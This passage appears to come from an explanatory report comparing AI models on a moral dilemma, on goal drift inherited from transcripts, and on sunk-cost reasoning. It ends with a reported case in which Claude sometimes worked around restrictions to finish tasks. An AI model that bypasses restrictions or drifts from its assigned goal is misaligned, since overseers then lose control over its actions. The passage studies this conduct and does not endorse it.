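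The reasoning model, o1-mini, more often endorsed sacrificing one person for five, but the gap between its two answers was also larger, at 59 points compared with 41.5 for GPT-4o. If we count only clear "yes" or "no" answers, GPT-4o has the larger gap, at 57 points compared with 33 for o1-mini. The data therefore don't settle which model's answers depend more on how the death comes about.

Newer models clearly resist goal drift better when they work from their own transcripts, but many can still inherit it from other models' transcripts. The sunk-cost studies can't show whether newer models do better, because Barkett et al. and Bose each tested only one model. The most recent models in the drift experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

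Reports from actual use cover newer models but lack controls. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its tasks. This behavior could come from a model that chose actions only by their results, one that gave the restrictions some weight but the task more, or one that misinterpreted what the restrictions covered. A more informative measure would be how often Claude breaks a restriction when a permitted route leads to the same result with slightly more time or effort.
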